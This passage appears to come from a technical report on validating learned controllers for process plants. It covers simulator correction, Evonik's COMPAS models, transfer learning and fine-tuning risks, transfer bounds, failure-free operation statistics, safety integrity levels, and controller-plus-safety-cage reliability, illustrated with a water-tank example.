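| 0.9 | 219 |

The gain is small until the correlation is high. In practice, engineers must also estimate the weight and the variance from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues warn that the resulting range may contain the true value less often than it should, and in their tests this got worse as they added simulated runs. Their own method avoids the problem. In a trial where one simulator setting stood in for the real robot, it always gave narrower ranges than the "real" runs alone, while the weighted method lost this advantage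 when the researchers required higher confidence.

The researchers also tried their method on a physical robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs, up to 700 extra simulated objects and a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of physical trials needed for the same precision by just over a quarter. For a second controller, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about a fifth. When the researchers tested the second controller only from easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulator gave no benefit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since applied the same kind of correction to fine manipulation by robots.

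The robot experiments scored partial success between 0 and 1, which gives more information than a pass or a fail. Plant engineers can use the robustness value, the smallest distance from the limit during a run, in the same way. Comparing how close the level came to 3.0 m in the simulator and on the plant, over fifty pairs of runs, would reveal a missing delay even if the tank never overflowed. This method is also more practical, because no operator would let a real vessel overflow three times to calibrate a simulator.

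The correction is valid only if the engineer chooses the pairs at random from the conditions of interest and the simulator starts each run from the same state and with the same disturbance as the plant. Pairs from fifty summer runs, for example, can't be used to correct the simulator's results for winter. A retrained controller also needs new pairs, because it may take the plant into states where the simulator is less accurate. Luo and colleagues add that an estimate of average performance is only one part of validation, and that rare, severe failures need separate tests.

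### Evonik's million simulations

The German chemical company Evonik uses AI models trained on synthetic data in live plants, though so far only to advise operators. Evonik describes the project, called COMPAS, in a November 2026 article. Its engineers first built a conventional simulation from physical models and laboratory measurements, and checked it against operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained AI models to reproduce the results. Evonik calls these grey-box models because they combine physical equations with machine learning. A full simulation can take hours, but the trained models produce a recommendation within seconds.

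The models run at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, one application separates 1-butene, a raw material, from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons, and another turns butenes into larger molecules. In the 1-butene plant, operators have seen the recommendations on a dashboard since late 2024 and decide whether to follow them. Daily steam use has since fallen by an average of 6%, and the product has stayed within specification. Evonik also reports a fall of more than 8.8% in carbon dioxide emissions and hopes for eventual savings of 9 to 18%.

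This is good evidence that models trained on simulations can be useful in a working plant. But the 6% comes from comparing periods before and after the dashboard, so changes in the feed or in how operators worked may account for part of it. Neither account includes how often operators rejected a recommendation, which would directly indicate how often the models were wrong.

The method also has two possible gaps, one between the AI model and the simulation and one between the simulation and the plant. Testing the model on simulated conditions kept out of training measures only the first. Evonik's check against operating data addresses the second, but only for conditions in which the plant has run. Evonik says its historical data cover a fraction of the possible plant states, which is why it needed the simulations. The evidence is therefore weakest for conditions that only the simulations cover.

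Operators can currently compensate for errors in the simulation by ignoring advice that looks wrong. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik is also developing a way to send the results to its control systems automatically. An error in the simulation would then reach the valves without human review, and the plant's response would feed into the next recommendation. Lower steam use under human supervision doesn't show how this closed loop would behave, so Evonik would have to test it separately, including during upsets and with faulty sensors.

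## What does transfer learning leave unproved?

Transfer learning can reduce the training data a controller needs and improve its average performance, but it does not show how often the controller will fail on its new plant. Failures depend on rare conditions and on how the new plant responds to each command, and an average score contains little information about either. Proofs, tests and cage settings from the first plant also can't be relied on if their assumptions don't hold on the new one.

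### Direct reuse and fine-tuning

Engineers can take a controller trained for one plant and install it unchanged on another, which is called direct reuse, or zero-shot transfer in research papers. They can also treat the first training as pretraining and continue it on the new plant or a simulator of it. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually needs less data than training from scratch. The "new" plant may be the old one after a change, such as a different feedstock, a replacement valve or a year of fouling.

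Heating systems provide some of the best evidence that transfer works on average. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained one controller on simulated building zones with randomly varied properties and another on a single zone. On that single zone, the first controller's combined penalty for energy use, discomfort and overworked equipment was 8.7% higher than the second's, but on a zone with different properties it was 51.4% lower. Because the penalty is a total, it doesn't show how often a room became too cold. *Very Exciting* (2026) reuses a pretrained building model for predictive control in 32 simulated buildings. The resulting controller outperformed a conventional one by 36.9% without any data from those buildings, but this too is an overall performance figure.

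*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a controller that went straight from a simulator to a real home in Madrid. Temperatures stayed within the comfort range except for brief peaks of less than 1 °C above it in one zone. The simulator did not accurately reproduce heat from sunshine. The trial took place in late March and early April, so it does not show how the controller would perform in midwinter.

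Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) write in *Building2Building* that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others, and they have created 6,000 simulated buildings to study the problem. Their benchmark divides a controller's total reward by that of a conventional controller, so a controller could score well over a year despite a few dangerous hours.

### Moving the controller to a half-size tank

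Suppose an operator moves the tank's learned controller to a tank with a floor area of 1 square metre instead of 2. The valve still has its 60 s delay. The same volume of water now changes the level twice as much:

h(next) = h + 10(w − u)

In the same surge test, the level starts at 2.0 m and the inflow jumps from 0.01 to 0.03. The level peaks at 3.80 m in the new tank, compared with 3.16 m in the old one.

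| Time | Level in the old tank (m) | Level in the half-size tank (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50 s | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 70 s | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| 110 s | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| 170 s | 3.16 | 3.38 |

The half-size tank passes its limit just after 50 s, but the first command that responds to the surge reaches the valve only at 70 s, so no controller could prevent this overflow from the same starting point. The operator has to run the smaller tank at a lower level or fit a faster valve.

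Steady operation hides this difference, just as it hides a valve delay, because both tanks settle at the same level.

### What the Ben-David bound can support

The best-known theoretical result on transfer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier that learns in one setting, the source, and then works in another, the target. For the tank, this could be a monitor that labels each set of readings as normal or faulty. In simplified form, the bound is

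target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

The source error is the share of cases the classifier gets wrong in the first setting.

The divergence measures how different the inputs are in the two settings, as far as this type of classifier can distinguish them. Any two classifiers of this type disagree at some rate in each setting, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates that any such pair can produce. Participants in the SMILE workshops wanted a measure of how closely training data match the place of use. The divergence is one candidate, because engineers can estimate it without knowing the correct labels.

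The best joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier of a given type can achieve. If it is large, no classifier of that type works well in both settings, and we cannot expect training on the source alone to produce a good one for the target.

If the source error is 1%, half the divergence is 5% and the best joint error is 2%, the bound on the target error is 8%. The true error may be much lower, but the bound is 800 times too large to support a claim of one failure in 10,000. To support that claim, half the divergence would have to be at most 0.01%, even if the other two terms were zero.

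The divergence can't be measured that precisely from ordinary plant records. Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance for the error in estimating it from samples. With 100,000 readings from each plant and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 20 percentage points for a fairly simple type of classifier (one with a VC dimension of 10, the usual measure of flexibility). Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 900 billion readings from each plant. The readings must also be independent, and successive readings from one tank are not independent.

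The best joint error is even harder to obtain. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that it is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose. The paper replaces it with the distance between the correct answers in the two settings, but the engineer doesn't know the correct answers for a new plant.

The bound also assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, but a controller's own commands can change that distribution. In steady operation, the half-size tank's readings can have zero divergence from the old tank's, yet the new tank can still overflow in a surge. The bound helps explain why transfer can fail, but it is not a method for certifying a controller.

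### When earlier training makes things worse

Negative transfer occurs when earlier training leaves a controller worse than one trained from scratch. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) includes an example from Atari video games. A network trained only on Pong scored 11.78. Pretraining on Breakout, another bat-and-ball game, raised the score to 12.69, but pretraining on Space Invaders lowered it to 5.89. However, surface similarity does not reliably predict which pretraining will help. When Breakout was the target, pretraining on Space Invaders helped more than pretraining on Pong.

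The loss can also be small enough to miss. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026), a simulated robot learned to pick up an object near an obstacle. Trained from scratch, it reached 70% success after about 1.3 million steps and finished at about 80%. When it had first learned a simpler reaching task, it needed 1.5 to 1.6 million steps to reach 70% and finished at 76 to 78%. The pretrained controller still improved steadily, so engineers would not have seen the loss without the run from scratch.

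Many reinforcement-learning methods also train a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the controller's updates. Two recent robotics and learning papers found little benefit in reusing a critic to save data. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a critic pretrained on 64 tasks started ahead of a new one but fell behind after one round of training. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compared pretrained and new critics on six tasks and found that pretraining gave little or no improvement and made results worse on several tasks.

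A process engineer can test for negative transfer by training a second controller from scratch in the simulator and comparing the two. The comparison should include violations as well as reward, because a controller can do better on one and worse on the other. In one set of tests in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), the methods with the highest success rates also had the highest safety costs.

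### What fine-tuning forgets

Fine-tuning can destroy skills that the controller will need later. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. At first, the controller visits only states near its starting point. Training the network to improve its behaviour there also changes its behaviour in distant states that it isn't visiting. By the time the controller reaches those states, it may have lost the skills to handle them.

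One experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall. The pretrained controller could already do the last two jobs. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lost those skills while learning the first two and ended up practically no better than a controller trained from scratch. When it was also trained to imitate its old behaviour in states from the earlier training, it completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

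How well the remedy works depends on which states the engineer keeps. A second method trains the new controller to imitate the old one only in states that the new one currently visits. This method worked best in the video game NetHack, where the old controller performed fairly well in the early states. It failed completely on the robot, because the old controller had never learned the first two jobs.

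Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, report an even faster drop in success. They pretrained simulated robot arms with multi-fingered hands to pick up objects and turn them to a target position, then tested them on inserting a peg into a hole. With direct reuse of the pretrained controllers, the robots succeeded more than half the time along most of the path, but success fell to 0% for one robot and 0.70% for the other at the final insertion. The pretraining did not include contact between an object and a hole.

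After a few updates of direct fine-tuning, the robot could no longer do even the part of the task it had mastered, and success fell to 0% in all five repeats. Making the controller's updates 100 times smaller prevented the collapse, but penalising departures from the old behaviour did not help at the original update size. Whether earlier skills survive can therefore depend on a setting in the training software that no inspection of the plant would reveal.

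Lee and colleagues also reported results from physical robots. One robot inserted the harder peg in 3 of 10 attempts using cameras alone, and in 8 of 10 after the researchers added touch sensors to its fingertips. That is a large improvement, but after only ten attempts, the true success rate with the sensors could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

In a plant, the distant states are start-ups, trips and rare upsets. A controller fine-tuned on data from three quiet months may lose its ability to handle a surge, even as its results on everyday operation improve. Engineers should rerun the old upset tests after every round of fine-tuning, updating the plant equation where necessary.

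### Violations during and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on real equipment is also risky during training. *SLowRL* (2026) counts falls and crashes while legged robots are fine-tuned to trot and jump. For trotting, updating the whole network caused an average of 14.25 failures per training run, or 7.5 with a safety mechanism. Combining a safety mechanism with updates restricted to a much smaller set of possible changes eliminated failures in all four repeats. The starting controller was deliberately fragile, so these counts are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting failures elsewhere.

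*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) reports a 75% lower crash ratio than a baseline method in lane-changing tests. An operator cannot judge from a relative reduction alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because a drop from 40% to 10% and a drop from 0.4% to 0.1% are both 75% reductions.

Safe training examples don't guarantee safe behaviour. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a general robot controller to play air hockey, using demonstrations that stayed within the robot's limits. On the physical robot, the controller's violations of these limits increased with further training. With an added safety module, the robot stayed within its limits and scored more often. This favours keeping a safety cage after transfer, provided engineers adapt it to the new plant.

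Transfer can also help with safety. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) transferred learned safety information to a new task, where the controller met its constraints sooner than one that learned this information from scratch. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) started with a controller trained under slightly wrong dynamics and continued training it on real hardware, where performance roughly doubled and the controller satisfied its safety constraint throughout. Both papers measure safety against a constraint during learning, which is more informative than measuring reward alone but doesn't give a failure rate over years of operation.

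Process control offers much less evidence of this kind. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning with data from the running process when the original model was inaccurate, and its example is a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The problem it addresses is that an inaccurate model makes the controller less than optimal. The operator of a reactor that can overheat would also need to know whether the inaccuracy makes the controller unsafe.

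### How much change can a controller tolerate?

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, ask how far a plant can change before its controller breaks a requirement. They define tolerance as the largest set of plant properties for which every possible run still meets the requirement. That set is intractable to calculate when the controller is a neural network and the simulator is complex, so they search for the smallest change that causes a failure, since small changes are the most likely to occur.

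The search has two layers. The outer layer chooses a change, such as a car whose steering responds 20% more strongly. The inner layer runs an ordinary falsification search on the changed system to find its worst run. The outer layer uses the result to choose the next change, aiming to find a system that fails while differing as little as possible from the original.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on six simulated systems, with up to 100 changes and 100 simulations of each. On a normalised scale, the smallest change that caused a failure ranged from 0.02 for a lunar lander to about 0.30 for the most tolerant system. A conventional one-layer search with the same limit of 10,000 simulations found no failure for the lander, so an engineer who relied on it could have concluded that a very fragile controller was tolerant.

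The tank example shows why the search should change several properties at once. The table gives the peak level during the same surge for different floor areas and valve delays.

| Valve delay | 2 m² | 1.5 m² | 1 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 m | 3.00 m | 3.00 m |
| 30 s | 3.00 m | 3.02 m | 3.21 m |
| 60 s | 3.16 m | 3.37 m | 3.80 m |

Halving the tank's area and delaying the valve by 30 s together cause an overflow, although either change alone is harmless. An engineer who changed one property at a time would therefore miss the problem.

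A change that breaks the controller sets a limit on its tolerance, but, as with any falsification search, failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which a fixed controller for a fusion device followed its target on four simulated plants reconstructed from separate experiments, including the one used for training. But four examples cannot show how much change the controller can tolerate.

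### What has to be redone after transfer

The work depends on whether the plant, the network or both have changed.

| Evidence | Same network, new plant | Fine-tuned network, same plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the network's output | Valid for the same range of inputs | Recalculate |
| Proof about the closed loop | Repeat | Repeat |
| Output cage and backup controller | Recalculate limits and recovery region | Keep, if they don't depend on the network |
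| Input monitor | Reset with data from the new plant | Update to match the new training data |
| Search for failing cases | Repeat | Repeat |
| Paired simulator and plant runs | Repeat | Repeat |
| Hazard study | Review for new equipment | Review for new operating conditions |

If both have changed, the engineer has to do the work in both columns. Failure-free operating hours from the first site need similar scrutiny.

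An old cage can be dangerous on a new plant because it appears to work. When the half-size tank is at 2.0 m with six commands of 0.01 in transit, a cage that still uses the old equation calculates a worst case of 2.6 m, but the correct figure is 3.2 m. The old cage therefore accepts commands when an overflow may already be unavoidable.

The corrected cage would override the controller in everyday operation, because at the controller's normal level of 2.5 m, with a steady outflow of 0.02, the corrected worst case is 3.1 m. The controller therefore needs to change as well. If its valve starts to open at 0.7 m instead of 1.5 m, the normal level falls to 1.7 m, and the surge that previously reached 3.80 m peaks at 3.0 m.

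With that repair, the controller passes the old test, but a new search finds another failure. Suppose the inflow is high for 120 s, low for 130 s and then high again. The tank empties during the low period, and the controller shuts the valve. Because of the delay, the valve stays shut well into the second surge, and the level reaches 3.40 m. The list of old failures is a good place to start testing, but it cannot replace a new search.

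### Re-verifying less

Re-verifying only what has changed saves work, but it requires a complete list of the changes and an argument that their effects stay within known parts of the system. The list is easy to produce for the controllers in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), because they are readable programs instead of networks. In one simulated transfer, the structure stayed the same and only a few constants changed, including the delay (from 11 to 8) and the feedback gain (from 0.3475 to 0.28), so a reviewer can check each one.

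A few changes can still alter behaviour substantially. Changing one number in the tank equation from 5 to 10 raised the peak by 64 cm. Fine-tuning a neural network may change every weight, so a list of the differences is of little use. Kresse and colleagues' cell-by-cell patches suit partial re-verification better, but they too can change which states the plant visits.

Robust training, usually through domain randomisation, assumes that the new plant lies within the training range and that the controller performs well even in the worst cases there. Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods generally give no formal guarantee, because they maximise a reward instead of checking a requirement. Boitel and Zhang's method gives more weight in training to simulated zones where the controller already scores well, and less to those that a conventional controller handles badly. This keeps the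 training realistic and stable, but a safety engineer would want extra tests in the difficult zones.

Some methods draw cautiously on several earlier plants to avoid negative transfer. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) tests one on a small grid game with three source versions, two close to the target and one far from it. The method drew on the most useful source and avoided negative transfer. The researchers could set the distances exactly because they knew the rules of every version, whereas an operator rarely knows how much two real plants differ.

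A guarantee under bounded shift comes closest to removing the need for a new proof. The engineer proves the requirement for every plant within stated limits, then shows that the new plant falls within them. For a tank with a prompt valve and floor area A, the original controller gives, above 1.5 m,

h(next) = h + (10/A)(w − 0.02(h − 1.5))

If A is at least 0.2 square metres, the right-hand side is largest at a level of 3.0 m and full inflow, where it equals 3.0 m. Below 1.5 m the valve is shut, and the level can rise in one step by at most 0.3/A, which is no more than 1.5 m. One proof therefore covers every tank with a floor area of at least 0.2 square metres, including the half-size tank, provided the valve responds promptly. An operator who measured the floor area but not the valve delay could still have a tank that can reach 3.80 m.

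## How much failure-free operation shows reliability?

If a controller runs for t hours without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 3/t times an hour. Showing a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years on a single unit. Earlier proofs and tests can shorten that time if engineers can justify their confidence in them. Retraining normally restarts the count, because the earlier hours were run on a different controller.

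### Deriving the 3/t rule

Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is

e^(−λt)

At a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours, a controller has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure and a 5% chance of running for 3,000. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a failure-free run, set the probability to 5%:

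e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/t

If the true failure rate were above 3/t, the chance of a failure-free run of length t would be below 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/t, a distinction that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) draw in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. That probability would also depend on what the engineers knew about the controller before the run.

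A single failure during the run raises the bound from 3/t to 4.7/t, and two raise it to 6.3/t. A good controller can also fail the test by chance. One with a true failure rate of one in 300,000 hours is three times better than a target of one in 100,000, but it has only a 37% chance of completing the 300,000 hours without a failure.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the failure rate is constant, the system does not change and the operational profile is representative, meaning that each operating condition occurs about as often during the count as in later use.

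A controller that always gives the same command in the same state can still fail at random. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that software is either right or wrong for each input, and that the randomness comes from the surroundings that supply the inputs. A failure rate therefore describes a controller in a particular plant. For example, the tank with the 60 s valve delay never overflows while the inflow stays at or below 0.02. After 30,000 hours at such inflows, the rule gives a bound of one failure in 10,000 hours, but the first lasting surge to 0.03 will make the tank overflow.

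Operating hours are also a poor measure of reliability in rare operations. If a plant has started up only twice under the learned controller, both times successfully, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next start-up fails is 78%, however many hours the plant ran in between.

The system assumed to stay unchanged includes the valves and sensors as well as the network. If scale builds up in the tank's valve, the failure rate rises over the hours counted, and the early hours make the tank look safer than it now is.

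### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 in IEC 61508 that limits how often a safety function, such as an interlock, may fail dangerously. For functions that act continuously or often, the limit is a rate per hour. For functions that act rarely, it is a probability of failure per demand, meaning each time the function is needed. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line at one demand a year. The table lists the limits for each level, as published by the instrument supplier PR electronics, and the failure-free operation needed to show with 95% confidence that a function's failures are within the level's upper limit.

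| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one unit | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 |

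An engineer can test a rarely used interlock far more quickly than a controller by creating demands on it. At one an hour, 300 test demands take less than two weeks. The test demands must resemble the real ones, including the faults that accompany them.

Thirty-four identical units could also collect 300,000 hours in a year. But plants with the same controller usually differ in their equipment and feed, and a heatwave that causes one to fail may affect the others on the same day.

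The distillation controller at ENEOS is not a safety function, so these levels do not apply to it, but its record can be compared with them. Control Global reports that the controller first ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or off-specification product. The rule bounds the rate of such events at about 3.6 in 1,000 hours. Four years of uninterrupted running would lower the bound to about 8.6 in 100,000 hours, still more than eight times the upper limit of SIL 1. The real bound is higher because the four years included shutdowns. The four-year record also uses a looser criterion, the absence of "model-related problems", and bad commands that the controller's limits may have blocked are not counted in either record.

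### Why longer testing does not solve the problem

Butler and Finelli considered much stricter targets, such as a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. One test unit would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and 10,000 units would take 114 years to produce one failure. They call any rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability", a band that includes SIL 3 and SIL 4. SIL 1 and SIL 2 fall in their moderate band, where the obstacle is more the time needed to test on one plant than a fundamental limit.

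They also considered slow systems, which are closer to process control. With one input an hour and 0.1 s of testing per input, the average wait for a failure at the same target falls to 32 years. They warn that slow systems usually need more computing time per input and that somebody still has to check each answer. For a process plant, a simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time would cover 300,000 hours in under two weeks. This would give the failure rate only in the simulator, so the engineer would still need paired runs on the plant and a realistic mix of disturbances.

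Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports tests of a command and control system in which total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

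Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a failure-free run says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge of the system would give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Observers with prior knowledge can be more confident, but most of their confidence then comes from that knowledge. In one form of the calculation, an observer starts with a median estimate of 999,000 hours to the next failure, and a failure-free test of 1,000 hours raises it only to a million.

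A supplier's good record is weak evidence for the same reason. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that chance is 86%, and even this assumes that the new project closely resembles the old ones.

These arguments predate modern machine learning but apply directly to it, because they depend on the amount of evidence, not on how the software was written. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. For a learned controller, this means relying on separate protection. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, which never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

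### Adding prior evidence conservatively

Bayesian inference can combine operating hours with evidence from proofs and tests, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers can justify a complete prior, yet its shape strongly affects the result when no failures have occurred.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the engineer states a target rate ε and a confidence θ that the controller already meets it. Many prior distributions fit those two numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After t failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

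θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)]

In the worst case, a controller that misses its target fails at a rate only just above p, so it takes a long period of operation to show that the controller is unacceptable.

The table shows how long the controller must run without failure to reach 95% confidence, given a target of one failure in a million hours and a claim of one in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the target is met | Failure-free hours | Years on one unit |
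|---|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 | 65 |
| 50% | 327,000 | 37 |
| 90% | 83,000 | 9.5 |

With strong prior evidence, the controller needs much less failure-free operation than the 300,000 hours the 3/t rule requires, but with weak evidence it needs more. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated how far driverless cars must travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical rule requires 275 million miles without a death, while their method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

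The 90% needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how many similar systems that passed the same checks later proved sound. A plant engineer could point to a verified safety cage, but has little such history for learned controllers. No amount of operation can support a claim better than the target, because the prior evidence gives no reason to believe in a lower failure rate.

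The method also requires far more mileage after a failure. For a claim of about four deaths per billion miles, one fatal crash raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method when one result may influence the next, which matters in a plant because uneventful hours usually follow one another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case chance that software will keep running without failure. This is closer to what an operator wants to know before the next planned shutdown.

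*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies reliability assessment to the monitor that approves or overrules a driverless car's machine-learning channel. It examines logs that record the monitor's errors but not their type, so four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four needless interventions or four missed dangers. The paper shows that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

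Records from a plant with a safety cage need the same detail. Salako and Muhammad note that, for cars, a safe outcome after an intervention does not show that the intervention was necessary, and the same is true of a plant. The engineer has to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, and an error in the simulator can cause it to be misclassified as necessary or unnecessary.

### Carrying the count to another plant

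The failure-free record of one plant can count towards another if there is good reason to think the second is no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues add to their method a numerical confidence that the failure rate is no higher in the new setting than in the old one. If the first plant has completed the 83,000 hours required with 90% prior confidence, their formula gives the failure-free hours needed at the second plant for the same claim.

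| Confidence that the second plant is no worse | Failure-free hours still needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 24,000 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 219,000 | 25 |

A doubt of 1% adds almost three years to the failure-free operation needed at the second plant. With a doubt of 20%, it needs more hours than the first plant did, because the engineer's original 90% confidence applied only to the first plant. A longer failure-free record at the first plant does not remove this doubt. A million hours there would raise the 219,000 hours needed at the second plant to about 299,000, because such a good record could also mean that the first plant is unusually easy to control.

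In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) let the engineer state prior confidence in both the old and the new setting. In their example, an unchanged driverless car moves from winter to summer traffic in the same city, and the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%. They treat this fall as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In their calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The numbers are illustrative and the short paper omits the proof, so the example does not justify using the same ratio elsewhere.

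In the same way, a process engineer could compare how often feed surges or cooling failures occur at two sites. The comparison also has to cover delays, volumes and equipment because, as the half-size tank shows, the same disturbance can be more dangerous at one site than at the other.

### What retraining does to the count

Under the 3/t rule, retraining resets the count of failure-free hours to zero. If engineers retrain a controller every six months, no version runs for more than about 4,400 hours. The upper bound on each version's failure rate then cannot fall below about 7 failures in 10,000 hours, even after 20 years without a failure. A controller that keeps learning during operation never accumulates hours as an unchanged system.

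One objection is that discarding a controller's whole record is too harsh, because retraining usually improves it. Zhao and colleagues' method can give some credit for that record if the old and new versions take the place of the two plants. The table above then applies, and the engineer has to justify 99% confidence that the new version is no worse. A better average score is not enough to justify that confidence, because fine-tuning can erase old skills. Retraining to correct a failure needs the same scrutiny. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do any amount of harm, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards seems able to show that the fix added no new fault.

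If a conventional safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the failure rate of the whole vehicle may stay roughly constant while its learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues mention this argument but accept it only as a first approximation, because retraining also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

### Controller and cage together

Suppose a learned controller makes an unsafe demand once in 1,000 hours, and its safety cage misses one such demand in 100. If the two fail independently, the rate of dangerous failures is

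1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 hours

Safety engineers apply the same relation to rarely used safety functions. The automation supplier Omron gives it as probability of failure on demand = hazard rate ÷ demand rate.

Now suppose that the controller and the cage share a level sensor, and that in a tenth of the unsafe demands a fault in that sensor blinds the cage. It misses all of those demands and one in 100 of the rest:

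1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 11 in 100,000 hours

The shared sensor makes dangerous failures eleven times as frequent. Improving the cage's logic hardly helps, because even if the logic missed only one in 1,000 of the other demands, the rate would still be about 10 in 100,000. If a second sensor reduced the blinded share from a tenth to a hundredth, the rate would fall to about 2 in 100,000, even with the original logic.

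Separate sensors do not guarantee that a learned controller and its safety cage will fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that two programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Foam in a column, for example, could cause errors in both the controller and the plant model in its cage. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at ultrareliable levels.

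Testing the controller and the cage separately takes much less time than testing them together, but only if the engineer creates unsafe demands artificially. The engineer needs about 3,000 failure-free hours to show that the controller makes fewer than one unsafe demand in 1,000 hours, and 300 successful interventions to show that the cage misses fewer than one in 100. At one demand in 1,000 hours, the plant would take 300,000 hours to produce those 300 demands naturally. However, the cage may handle artificial demands better than those the controller really makes.

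Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call the saving "illusory" because the share of dangers a monitor catches depends on the controller it watches. They trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved versions of it at several stages of training. Each version drove without a monitor, and the researchers then replayed the crashes with a laser-based monitor that could brake during the last two seconds. More training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and could even make the network safer by itself but the car with its monitor less safe. The networks were still at an early stage of training, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens with a mature controller.

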